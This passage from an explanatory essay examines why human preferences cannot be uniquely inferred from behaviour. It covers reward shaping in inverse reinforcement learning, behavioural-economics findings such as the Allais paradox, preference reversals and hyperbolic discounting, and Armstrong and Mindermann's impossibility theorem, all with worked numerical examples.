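The woman at home stays 73% of the time and leaves 27%, so staying is worth ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27) ≈ 1 more than leaving. But Q includes everything she expects to happen later, and the formula does not separate the immediate reward from the future. Rust discussed this problem in 1994. In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved that if a person is noisily rational, and the noise scale, transition probabilities and discount factor are known, potential shaping accounts for all of the remaining ambiguity. This includes the unknown zero point, since giving every state the same potential changes all the rewards by the same constant. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement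 Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends identification results of this kind from finite sets of states and actions to continuous ones.

A perfectly rational person's behaviour leaves much more about her values open. Skalse and colleagues show that an observer can assign any value to each state, then choose any rewards that make the actions she takes there worth exactly that value and all other actions worth less. If she never leaves home, leaving could be worse for her than staying by 1 unit or by 1,000.

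### When the road closes

This ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what she should do in the same situation, because a machine that learned any of the shaped rewards would recommend the same actions. Skalse and colleagues generalise this into a test, under which ambiguity in a reward function is harmless if every candidate leads to the same answer to the question at hand.

Suppose the road to the shop closes, so that "leave" now keeps her at home. The woman with the original rewards still loses 1 for a wasted attempt, so she stays. An observer using the shaped rewards would expect her to gain 8 each time she tries to leave and never lose it again at the shop. Trying in every period would be worth 8 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 80, so he would predict that she tries forever. In the noisy version, he would predict that she tries 99.97% of the time, when she would actually try 27% of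 the time.

In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.5, the dieter got 2.5 from cake, 2 from walking past the bakery and 0 from the evening of illness after eating cake. If a friend doesn't know how much she minds being ill, another set of rewards fits her behaviour just as well: 1.5 for cake, 2 for walking past and 2 for an evening of illness. These rewards come from giving illness a potential of −2, and they leave the total value of buying cake at 3.5 and walking past at 4. Under the first set she loves cake but gives it up for her health, while under the second she doesn't much like cake and doesn't mind being ill. If someone offered her a pill that prevents the illness, she would start buying cake under the first set of rewards but not the second.

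In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas gave a similar warning about policy forecasts. A model that summarises how people behaved under one set of rules can fail when the rules change, because people adapt. Cao and colleagues cite this as a reason to look for the rewards people actually face rather than any rewards that fit their behaviour.

Recording the rewards in more detail would not solve the problem. The observer wrote down 8 for leaving home, when most of it was an advance for arriving at the shop. If he had attached the advance to the arrival, she would not receive it when the road was closed. Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping attaches rewards to arrivals, which is why it preserves the best policy in every environment with the same discount factor. But the observer has never seen her try to leave and fail, so his observations don't determine the reward for that event, and he can assign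 it any number. Skalse and colleagues prove this more generally for rewards that depend on where an action leads. Wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, rewards that fit the old behaviour can imply any expected reward.

### What the person believes

So far the observer has known where each action leads and assumed that the woman knows too. If she is wrong about the world, as the dieter with the mislabelled cake was, the same choice can express a very different preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued for this reason that economists cannot equate preference with choice. People choose based on their beliefs, so an observer can infer a preference from a choice only if they already know the beliefs behind it.

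A person's bets reveal only the probability she gives an event multiplied by the value she places on money if it happens. Suppose a woman can have a ticket that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow or one that pays £10 if it stays dry, and she values the rain ticket one and a half times as much. She may think the chance of rain is 60% and value the money equally in any weather. She may think it is 50% and value money one and a half times as much on a wet day, when she will want a taxi. Or she may think it is only 25% and value money four and a half times as much in the rain. When the value of money depends on what happens, economists call it *state-dependent utility*. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which derives both beliefs and utilities from choices between bets, separates the two by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever happens.

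Beliefs also add many unknowns. In the example with 10 situations and 3 actions, each of the 30 combinations could lead to any of the 10 situations, so it takes nine independent probabilities to describe her beliefs about each combination. An observer who had to infer her beliefs as well as her rewards would have 270 more unknowns and the same 20 measurements. Economists usually avoid this by assuming rational expectations and estimating the true probabilities from records of what happened.

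Anderson and colleagues took the opposite approach in a 2025 study of professional tennis, which Rawat and Rust describe. They assumed that servers get a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and restricted the form that servers' beliefs could take. They then used where players served to infer what they believed about how serve direction affects their chance of winning the game. The assumption about rewards is reasonable because the rules of tennis define winning, but researchers have no comparable rule for setting the reward a dieter gets from eating cake.

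Even when an agent's beliefs about past cases are accurate, an observer may be unable to predict its next choice. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine an AI system that recommends one of two treatments and knows exactly how each affects the patients it has seen. It then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on every past observation but favour different treatments for the new patients. The first and second treatments score 0.8 and 0.2 in one model, and 0.4 and 0.8 in the other. An observer who knows what outcomes the system is trying to achieve still can't tell which model guides it, so he can't rule out either treatment. In other cases he can sometimes rule out a choice, particularly if the new condition was already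 common among the earlier patients.

### Ways to narrow the possibilities

Economists' standard remedy is to fix the reward for one action in every situation, which they call an *anchor action*. With 10 situations this supplies exactly the 10 missing numbers. Kang gives a proof, which he credits to Magnac and Thesmar, and it works on the woman at home. Suppose the observer assumes that staying put always pays 0, and the noise scale is 1. The value V of being in either place then satisfies

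V = 0.9V − ln P(stay) = 0.9V + 0.313,

so V is 3.13. Whatever she does, the future is worth 0.9 × 3.13 = 2.82 to her today. Staying pays nothing now, so its total value is 2.82. Her choices show that leaving is worth 1 less, or 1.82. Subtracting the future from this gives an immediate reward of −1, the true cost of moving.

Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right that it rules out no pattern of behaviour, since the observer can always find rewards that fit the behaviour with the anchor in place. But if the woman dislikes being at the shop, assuming that staying there has a reward of 0 gives the wrong rewards, and her behaviour won't reveal the mistake until something like a road closure tests the assumption. Anchors are most convincing when evidence from outside the choices supports them. Rust, for example,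 could take the price of a new bus engine from the company's accounts. Rawat and Rust also describe a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, in which Lee and colleagues set the payoff for giving up on a story at 0.

The observer can also watch her in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, provided that the environments differ enough and her rewards stay the same. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains in terms of shaping how the environments must differ. They are too similar if shaping the true rewards with one set of potentials in the first environment and another set in the second can produce the same wrong rewards. Closing the road makes the environments different enough. With the road open, both sets of rewards fit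 her behaviour, but with it closed, one implies that she will try to leave 27% of the time and the other that she will hardly ever stay. This does not solve the problem of beliefs, because the observer must still assume that she knows about the closure.

Amin and Singh had already explored this remedy in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They argued that some of the ambiguity, such as the choice of units, is unavoidable but in some ways superficial, and that an experimenter can remove the rest by choosing the right environments in which to observe the person. In one version of the problem, a few environments are enough. A sequel, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), points out that the cooperative game Hadfield-Menell and Russell had proposed for safe AI takes place in a single environment, so the ambiguity persists even though the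 person can help the robot.

Choosing the environments matters more when the person is responding to someone else. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds, as when rangers patrol a reserve and poachers decide where to hunt. They prove that if the rangers never vary their patrols, they may be unable to learn how the poachers would respond to different ones, even from unlimited observations. When the leader chooses strategies to learn from the responses, the loss from not knowing the follower's rewards shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. Rearranging someone's life to find out what she values is much harder than changing patrols, which rangers can do fairly easily.

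Differences in patience can help identify rewards, just as differences in environment can. Someone who cared nothing about tomorrow would respond only to immediate rewards, so she would leave home at once if the reward for leaving were really 8. Cao and colleagues show that observing two people with the same rewards but different discount factors can be enough, and Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that uses different planning horizons to recover the discount factors as well. Both methods need people who want the same things but differ in how far ahead they look, which is easier to arrange with machines than with people. A known deadline can also help if the rewards stay the same and the observer knows what the final state is worth, because the future matters less as the deadline approaches.

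Other researchers narrow the possibilities by assuming that rewards are simple. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that can change over time, and look for those that change least often or depend on the fewest features. Their algorithm for finding the rewards that change least often is exact and efficient. In the home and shop example, choosing the simplest rewards would mean picking the original ones, which take only two values, over the shaped ones, which take four. That choice happens to be correct, but someone with complicated feelings about the shop would behave the same way.

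A stronger assumption is that rewards depend only on where a person is, not on what she does there. In 2018 Justin Fu and colleagues used it in a method called adversarial IRL. When they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, the learned reward was still good enough for the robot to develop a new way of crawling. An earlier method, which copied behaviour without separating out the reward, failed completely. Kang shows that adversarial IRL's guarantee also needs well-connected states, an exact solution to the training problem and actions whose outcomes are certain. The assumption is false for the woman at home, and the observer can tell because she prefers to stay wherever she is. If location alone determined her rewards, staying at home would mean that home is better than the shop, but staying at the shop would mean the opposite.

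People's judgments can supply information that their actions do not. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons between fragments of behaviour, some as short as one step, determine the reward for every event that can happen, if the noise scale is known. If the woman were asked to compare a single trip to the shop with one period at home, she would usually prefer the period at home under the original rewards and the trip under the shaped ones. She must judge each fragment on its own, because if she also thinks about what would happen next, her answers will again combine present and future rewards.

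Some questions have the same answer under every reward function that fits the behaviour. If a bus subsidy lowers the cost of moving by a known 0.5, in the same units as her rewards, the original and shaped rewards predict the same new behaviour and the same gain to her from any given starting point, because the subsidy does not change the transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who identify whole classes of such predictions. They also report that *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which rewards learned in several environments will work in a new one, even if the observer cannot fully identify them.

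Even with all these remedies, the observer must know how the person turns her rewards into actions. To calculate that moving lowered the woman's reward by 1, he had to assume that she stayed 73% of the time because of softmax noise of a known size. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people's behaviour is rarely perfectly optimal and rarely fits the softmax formula.

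## Systematic human error and its return as a criticism

Softmax allows for mistakes, but it assumes that a person still picks the better of two options more than half the time, so an observer who watches for long enough will rank them correctly. If a systematic bias makes her choose the worse option more often, more data will make the observer more confident in the wrong ranking. And if her choice depends on how the question is worded, she may have no settled preference between the options. Much of behavioural economics consists of experiments that try to distinguish these possibilities.

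### The Allais paradox

Economists extend utility to gambles by multiplying the utility of each prize by its probability and adding the results. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of questions to show that people do not choose this way. The first is a choice between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is a choice between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million.

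Allais expected people to take the certain 100 million in the first question and the chance of 500 million in the second. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice means that u(100) is greater than 0.1u(500) + 0.89u(100), so 0.11u(100) is greater than 0.1u(500). The second choice means that 0.11u(100) is less than 0.1u(500), so no utility function fits both choices.

*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reanalysed 81 experiments and concluded that the paradox is fragile. It was strong in a 1979 study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which 59% of 75 people chose as Allais predicted and nobody made the opposite pair of choices. But when Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller used small real prizes in a laboratory, only 6 of 74 people violated expected utility theory in either direction. Blavatskyy and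 colleagues found that the paradox appears most reliably with large hypothetical prizes, and that some ways of dividing up the probabilities reverse it.

Few researchers can afford to run experiments with large real prizes. In *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) ran one with students in Nairobi, where the top prize of 50,000 Kenyan shillings, about $400, was worth several months' income. Violations became more common as the stakes rose, as Allais had expected.

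Economists still disagree about a related pattern, the *common ratio effect*. Many people prefer a guaranteed 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so expected utility theory requires the same choice in both.

Random error can produce a similar pattern. Suppose everyone values the certain 3,000 at 2 units more than the gamble, and the noise scale is 1. Then 88% choose the 3,000. Dividing the probabilities by four shrinks the gap to 0.5, and only 62% choose the safer option. If the errors are independent, about 33 people in 100 will switch from safe to risky and only 7 will switch the other way, even though their preferences are identical and orderly.

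To get round this, *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) asked 900 people to put values on the gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic effect. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) replies that valuations can be biased too, and proposes counting the effect only when the majority choice flips, which the noise in the example above could never cause. By that standard, 41% of 143 earlier experiments show the effect and 7% show its reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, the effect and its reverse each occur 10% of the time.

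The Allais pattern therefore seems to be systematic for some prizes and hard to distinguish from noise for others. It may not be a mistake, because someone who values certainty for its own sake can choose as Allais predicted without regret. In that case, the observer's assumption that she averages utilities is wrong.

### Preference reversals

A bet with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 pays $3.95 on average. A bet with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 pays almost the same, $3.94. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose one bet from each of six such pairs, and later to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

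Anyone who prefers the safer bet should ask a higher price for it than for the riskier one. But 127 of the students, or 73%, put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of the students never made it. Random error would not produce such a lopsided result. The students were not indifferent between the bets either, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

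Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. They have no such starting point when choosing between bets. In a second experiment, the amount people could win affected their prices but not their choices, while the amount they could lose affected their choices but not their prices.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where 44 volunteers, including seven casino dealers, played with their own money. When players chose the safer of two favourable bets, they priced the riskier one higher 81% of the time. When they chose the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher 10% of the time. Players also reversed their preferences on unfavourable bets, so they were probably not just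 asking high prices in the hope of keeping their bets.

Economists suspected a flaw in the experiments. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) set out "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They tested several explanations, including that the subjects lacked a financial incentive, misunderstood the task or distrusted psychologists. The reversals persisted, and they remain among the best-replicated findings in the field.

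One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students chose a safer bet over a riskier one all three times. He priced the safer bet at 400 points each time, and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. If the bets were worth these prices to him, a trader could sell him the riskier bet for 550, swap it for the safer one, which he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer and own neither bet. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked him afterwards, he said he was satisfied with his prices and his choices.

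An observer could trust the choices and call the prices a mistake, or the other way round. The experiments show that each way of asking has a consistent effect on the answer, but they don't show that either answer is right. If one is, the error in the other is systematic. But the student may have had no ranking of the two bets until somebody asked him for one.

### Frames, mugs, anchors and defaults

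The same doubt arises when only the wording changes. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. One group could save 200 for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group saw the same options described as deaths, either 400 for certain or a two-in-three chance of 600, and 78% chose the gamble. A 2014 project that repeated the experiment in dozens of samples found the effect again, at about half the original size. The shift is systematic, but an observer who wants to infer the respondents' true preference must decide which wording reveals it.

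Tversky and Kahneman explained such results partly by *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to some students and asked what they would sell them for. The median price was $7.12. Other students, who could choose to receive either a mug or money, valued the mug at $3.12. In 2005, however, Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found that the usual gap between buyers' and sellers' prices disappeared when they gave people anonymity, training and practice. Researchers still dispute how general loss aversion is and whether it is an error. An owner's high price reflects what she wants if she would miss the mug, but it is a mistake if she has overestimated how much she would miss it.

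In a study published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars, say whether they would pay that much for each of several products, and then state the most they would pay. The digits had nothing to do with the products, but students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they seemed to know which they preferred without knowing what either was worth to them.

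Later studies have found weaker effects on prices, and some have found almost none. Anchors affect factual estimates, such as the height of a mountain, much more reliably. Where the effect on prices occurs, it is systematic, but it looks random to an observer who doesn't know the digits. Averaging over many students would cancel out the differences between high and low digits, but it would not show that any one student had a settled price.

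Default effects have held up better. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had begun enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Of these employees, 86% took part, compared with 49% of similar employees who had to sign up. Most of those enrolled automatically also kept the contribution rate and fund the company had picked. Later research has confirmed that defaults change what people choose, though the long-run effect on savings is smaller, partly because people change jobs and withdraw the money.

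The error is systematic, since people stick with the default option on the form, but it has several possible explanations. An employee may be putting off the paperwork, may take the default as advice, or may never have formed a view about how much to save. An economist who inferred her preference from her choice would conclude that she wanted a pension if she was hired under the new rules and did not want one if she was hired under the old rules.

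### A preference that changes with the date

The dieter may order a salad when she books lunch for next week and still buy cake at the counter today. In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen found this pattern among office workers, who chose unhealthy snacks much more often when they would get them at once than when choosing for the following week.

*Hyperbolic discounting* is a standard explanation. In its simplest form, the value of a reward is its amount divided by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives. Suppose a woman can have 5 units on one date or 10 units two days later.

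| When she decides | Value of the 5 units | Value of the 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days before the 5 units are due | 5 ÷ 11 = 0.45 | 10 ÷ 13 = 0.77 |
| On the day they are due | 5 ÷ 1 = 5 | 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3 |

Ten days ahead, a person plans to wait for the larger of two rewards. On the day, she takes the smaller one, though neither the rewards nor her information has changed.

Suppose an observer assumes that she has a constant daily discount factor, β. Under this assumption, her choice depends only on whether 10β² is greater than 5, however far ahead she decides, because the larger reward always comes two days after the smaller one. Her plan implies that β is above 0.71 and her later choice implies that it is below 0.71, so no single discount factor fits both.

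If he sees only the later choice, he will conclude that she discounts rewards by more than 29% a day. At that rate, 1,000 units in a month would be worth at most 0.03 units to her now, so he would expect her to refuse to give up even one unit today for them. By her own formula, they are worth 1,000 ÷ 31, or about 32 units.

He might instead treat her discount factor as known, as economists often do, and infer her rewards. With a factor of 0.99, he would have to conclude that the larger reward is worth no more than about 5.1 to her, when it is worth 10. If he uses a softmax model and repeatedly sees her plan to wait and then give in, he will conclude that she hardly cares which reward she gets and chooses almost at random, even though anyone who knows the date could predict her choices perfectly.

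Hyperbolic discounting is disputed in some settings. In a 2015 experiment, Ned Augenblick and colleagues found little inconsistency between people's plans and their later choices when they chose between payments at different dates, and considerably more when they scheduled tedious work. Where the inconsistency occurs, it is systematic, but the hyperbolic formula doesn't establish whether the plan or the later choice is the mistake.

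### Inferring the mistakes along with the preferences

One response is to include the biases in the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, argued that treating systematic errors as noise leads to mistaken conclusions about what people want. They gave the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict his smoking very well and still get his values wrong.

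They described agents who walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. The choices include a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop, one slightly closer to the start. Each place gives a reward on arrival and a second reward one step later, so a doughnut can be enjoyable at first and regrettable afterwards. The agents discount hyperbolically. A *naive* agent wrongly expects to stick to her plan, while a *sophisticated* one foresees that she will change her mind.

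Suppose a doughnut gives 6 units immediately and −6 one step later, while the café gives nothing immediately and 6 one step later. The short route to the café takes five steps and passes the farther doughnut shop after three.

| Steps walked | Value of a doughnut at the farther shop | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6/4 − 6/5 = 0.3 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| 2 | 6/2 − 6/3 = 1 | 6/5 = 1.2 |
| 3 (at the shop door) | 6/1 − 6/2 = 3 | 6/4 = 1.5 |

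Alice, who is naive, sets out for the café but gives in at the door of a doughnut shop on the way. Beth, who is sophisticated, foresees that she would give in too. If a detour that avoids the doughnut shops takes six steps, the café is still worth 6/8 = 0.75 to her at the start. She takes the detour because that is more than the 0.3 she would get by taking the short route and giving in, or the 0.5 she would get at the nearer doughnut shop if it is two steps away.

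Under standard IRL, neither path makes sense. If Alice wanted a doughnut, she should have gone to the nearer shop, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Evans and colleagues instead used Bayesian inference to calculate how probable many combinations of rewards, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and agent types were, given the path. For Alice's path, the most probable explanations were either a great deal of noise or a naive agent who liked the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

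The researchers compared the program with human judges. They told 120 people that the agent knew which places were open and had gone to the café before. These judges rated temptation the most plausible explanation of both paths. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without being given this background. They more often suggested that the agent did not know about the nearer shop, or simply liked the farther one better. The program ranked the same three explanations highest for each path.

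In a final test, 50 people saw an agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking Beth's detour to get there. 54% of them inferred that the agent preferred the café, and the program gave this a probability of 59%. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. The reported margin on the human figure was 7 points either way, so people may have been evenly split.

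These experiments show that the program reasons somewhat as people do, but not that it finds out what someone values. The agents were imaginary, so they could not be asked what they valued, and Evans and colleagues acknowledged that the field needed a better standard than human guesses. The result also depended on their assumptions. They decided which biases were possible, gave every combination a starting probability, and treated the agent's undiscounted rewards as her real preferences.

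Researchers have since extended the approach to other biases. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer from an agent's behaviour what it is paying attention to, and apply the method to traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. The drivers were trained programs, so the method has yet to be tested on the attention of human drivers.

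### Why more data might not help

In 2015 Paul Christiano, who later worked on learning from human comparisons, described what he called the "easy goal inference problem". Given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, the task is to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He argued that even this problem was still wide open.

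He argues that if the machine only has to drive as well as an expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better. But a perfect copy of a person repeats her mistakes. Improving on her decisions requires separating the behaviour to keep from the behaviour to discard, which is the role of the model of her errors. Predictive accuracy cannot show whether that model is right, because the table already predicts everything she does.

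Christiano accepted that simple error models work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another. He doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company, and thought that describing how people fall short of their goals might be as hard as describing human behaviour in full. He did not expect psychology to solve the problem either, since the most principled answer to what the brain is optimising might be reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to pursue for them. His argument rested on the lack of any known method, and the proof that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from irrationality came three years later.

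Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, and Owain Evans made the problem more concrete in 2017. They described it as *misspecification*, which means that the model of someone's decision-making differs from how she in fact decides. In one of their examples, a woman has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. A hyperbolic discounter might well do this. If the work has an unpleasantness of 1 when she does it today, it seems to have only 0.5 when she leaves it until tomorrow, and the comparison is the same every morning until the deadline. But a consistent person who cared about the task would do it at once. After six days of waiting, a model that allowed only for random error assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task, while a model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to that.

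Steinhardt and Evans also explained why checking predictions may not expose the mistake. If someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve a goal on the hundredth, a model in which she enjoys boring work will be right 99% of the time. A model that includes her goal but gets some details of her plan wrong could easily score worse. In this case, at least, a new situation would help. If a shortcut to the goal appears, she will take it, and the first model will be wrong.

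Their example of a smoker called Bob is harder. Bob would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that he values smoking therefore correctly predicts his behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, including ones nobody has observed. Steinhardt and Evans thought the theory could still be false. Someone might reply that Bob does prefer to smoke and merely wishes he didn't. The two sides could disagree about whether to offer him a cigarette even if they agreed about everything he would do.

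### What economists had already said

Much of this was familiar. Economists had known since Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s that people might not follow through on their plans, and Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin had analysed naive and sophisticated people in 1999. Evans and colleagues cited O'Donoghue and Rabin for the distinction, and in their slides they placed IRL beside structural estimation, the economists' name for work like Rust's. The example of the smoker who wishes to quit illustrates Sen's objection to equating choice with welfare, and the example of the agent who doesn't know about the nearer shop illustrates Hausman's point about beliefs.

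Evans and colleagues developed a general way to write such biases as short programs and infer them together with preferences and beliefs. Christiano asked what would still be missing if data and computing power were unlimited. He also made it more urgent to know which choices are mistakes. An economist who recommends automatic enrolment already needs to know this, but she is advising on a single decision that people can reverse. A machine that acts for people across much of their lives would need to know it for almost every decision.

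### Whether the errors are sensible

All these criticisms rely on the assumption that people make systematic mistakes. Some psychologists and computer scientists think many apparent mistakes are sensible responses to limited time and information, a view known as *resource rationality*. It builds on Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality in the 1950s and on *bounded optimality*, which Russell helped to develop in the 1990s. On this view, a person should be judged by whether she makes the best use of her limited capacity for thinking. Researchers at a 2015 workshop at NIPS, a machine learning conference, were using these ideas to reassess the evidence for human irrationality.

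Anchoring illustrates the argument. Suppose a shopper has just seen a price of £80 and is working out the most she would pay for a keyboard that is worth £40 to her. She starts at £80, and each step of thought halves the remaining error but takes effort she values at £3. The first three steps remove £20, £10 and £5 of error. A fourth would remove only £2.50, so she stops and says £45. Her answer is biased towards the anchor, but thinking for longer would have left her worse off.

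This could help an observer, because it replaces an arbitrary list of biases with a single principle from which he can calculate them. But he would also need to know what thinking costs her, which is another unknown. If each step cost £6, a shopper who valued the keyboard at £33 would stop after two steps and give the same answer of £45.

If people make errors to save effort, as the theory holds, they should make fewer when more money depends on the answer. But Gneezy and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Benjamin Enke and colleagues in the same Nairobi laboratory, which found that very high stakes made people spend 40% longer on problems with correct answers but improved their performance only slightly or not at all. A defender could argue, perhaps rightly, that the extra thinking was too unproductive to help. But the theory will be hard to refute if assumptions about how much effort thinking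 takes can be adjusted to fit any result.

Even where resource rationality correctly explains a choice, we still cannot infer the person's preference from it. The dieter may be reasonable not to check every label in the bakery, since checking takes time and most labels are accurate. If a label is wrong, she can buy a cake she does not want without making any error of reasoning.

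## Why preferences and irrationality cannot be inferred together

Christiano knew of no way to work out what a person wants from a complete table of what she would do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the table alone is never enough. An observer also has to assume something about how the person makes mistakes, and her behaviour cannot establish that assumption. The Future of Humanity Institute, where both men had worked, announced the paper's acceptance by the NeurIPS conference in 2018 under its earlier title, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*.

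### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two functions. Her reward function, R, takes values between −1 and 1. Her planner, p, takes a reward function and returns a policy, so p(R) is what she would do if R were what she wanted. The planner includes everything that affects how she acts on what she wants, including skill, forgetfulness, false beliefs and weak self-control. A perfectly rational planner returns the policy that earns the most reward, while a naive hyperbolic discounter's planner returns a policy in which she sets out for the café but ends up at the doughnut shop.

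If the woman's policy is π, any pair with p(R) = π is a decomposition of it. The observer's task is to find the right one. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that he knows how the world works and what she would do in every situation. He can already predict her perfectly, so he would learn nothing by watching her for longer. Real observers know far less, so anything impossible for him is also impossible for them.

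Their Theorem 1 has two parts. First, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Second, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes it produce that policy. The first part can be proved in one line by choosing the planner that returns the given policy for every reward function. A woman with this planner would behave the same way whether she loved cake, hated it or had no feelings about it. The second part is true by definition.

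Her behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. When the observer knew how she made mistakes, watching her after the road closed resolved the ambiguity from potential shaping. It does not help here, because her policy already specifies what she would do after the closure, and the theorem applies to the whole policy.

Armstrong's October 2017 post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a simple agent that presses button 0 over and over. If an outsider presses button X, the agent switches to button 1, and pressing X again switches it back. The agent may want to press button 0, with X acting like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press button 1, with X releasing it from an annoying social obligation. Or X may change which button it enjoys pressing. All three explanations fit everything the agent will ever do.

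### Two days of salad or cake

A small example shows how little the observer learns. A woman eats either salad or cake on Monday and again on Tuesday, so she has four possible policies. On each day she prefers one food to the other, which gives four possible rankings. A planner assigns a policy to each ranking, and the table shows four of the many possible planners.

| What she prefers (Monday, Tuesday) | Rational planner | Contrary planner | Planner that gives in on Tuesdays | Planner that ignores preferences |
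|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad, salad | Salad, salad | Cake, cake | Salad, cake | Salad, cake |
| Salad, cake | Salad, cake | Cake, salad | Salad, cake | Salad, cake |
| Cake, salad | Cake, salad | Salad, cake | Cake, cake | Salad, cake |
| Cake, cake | Cake, cake | Salad, salad | Cake, cake | Salad, cake |

Suppose a woman eats salad on Monday and cake on Tuesday. If she is rational, she got what she wanted on both days. If she always chooses the opposite of what she wants, she got what she wanted on neither day. If she gives in to temptation on Tuesdays, she wanted salad on Monday but could have wanted either on Tuesday. If her choices don't depend on her preferences, her preferences could be anything.

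Each planner assigns one of the four policies to each of the four rankings, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 planners. Combining them with the four rankings gives 1,024 pairs. A pair fits her behaviour if its planner assigns "salad, cake" to the pair's ranking. The planner can assign any policy to the other three rankings, so 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners fit for each ranking, which makes 256 pairs. The count would be the same if she had eaten anything else.

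If the observer starts with every pair equally likely, he gives each ranking a probability of 25%. After watching her on both days, he gives each ranking 64 chances in 256, which is still 25%, so he has learned nothing about what she likes to eat. He has learned something about her planner. He can rule out the 81 planners that never produce "salad, cake" under any ranking, and the planner that always produces "salad, cake", regardless of her preferences, becomes four times as likely as it was because it fits what he saw under every ranking.

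In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) describe the same gap as a difference in information, because a planner and a reward function together contain more information than the policy they produce. In the example, picking out one pair from 1,024 takes 10 yes-or-no answers, but her behaviour provides only two, enough to pick out one policy from four. They conclude that a machine cannot learn human values from unlabelled behaviour. Someone has to label at least some of it, by saying which actions were mistakes or which outcomes the person wanted.

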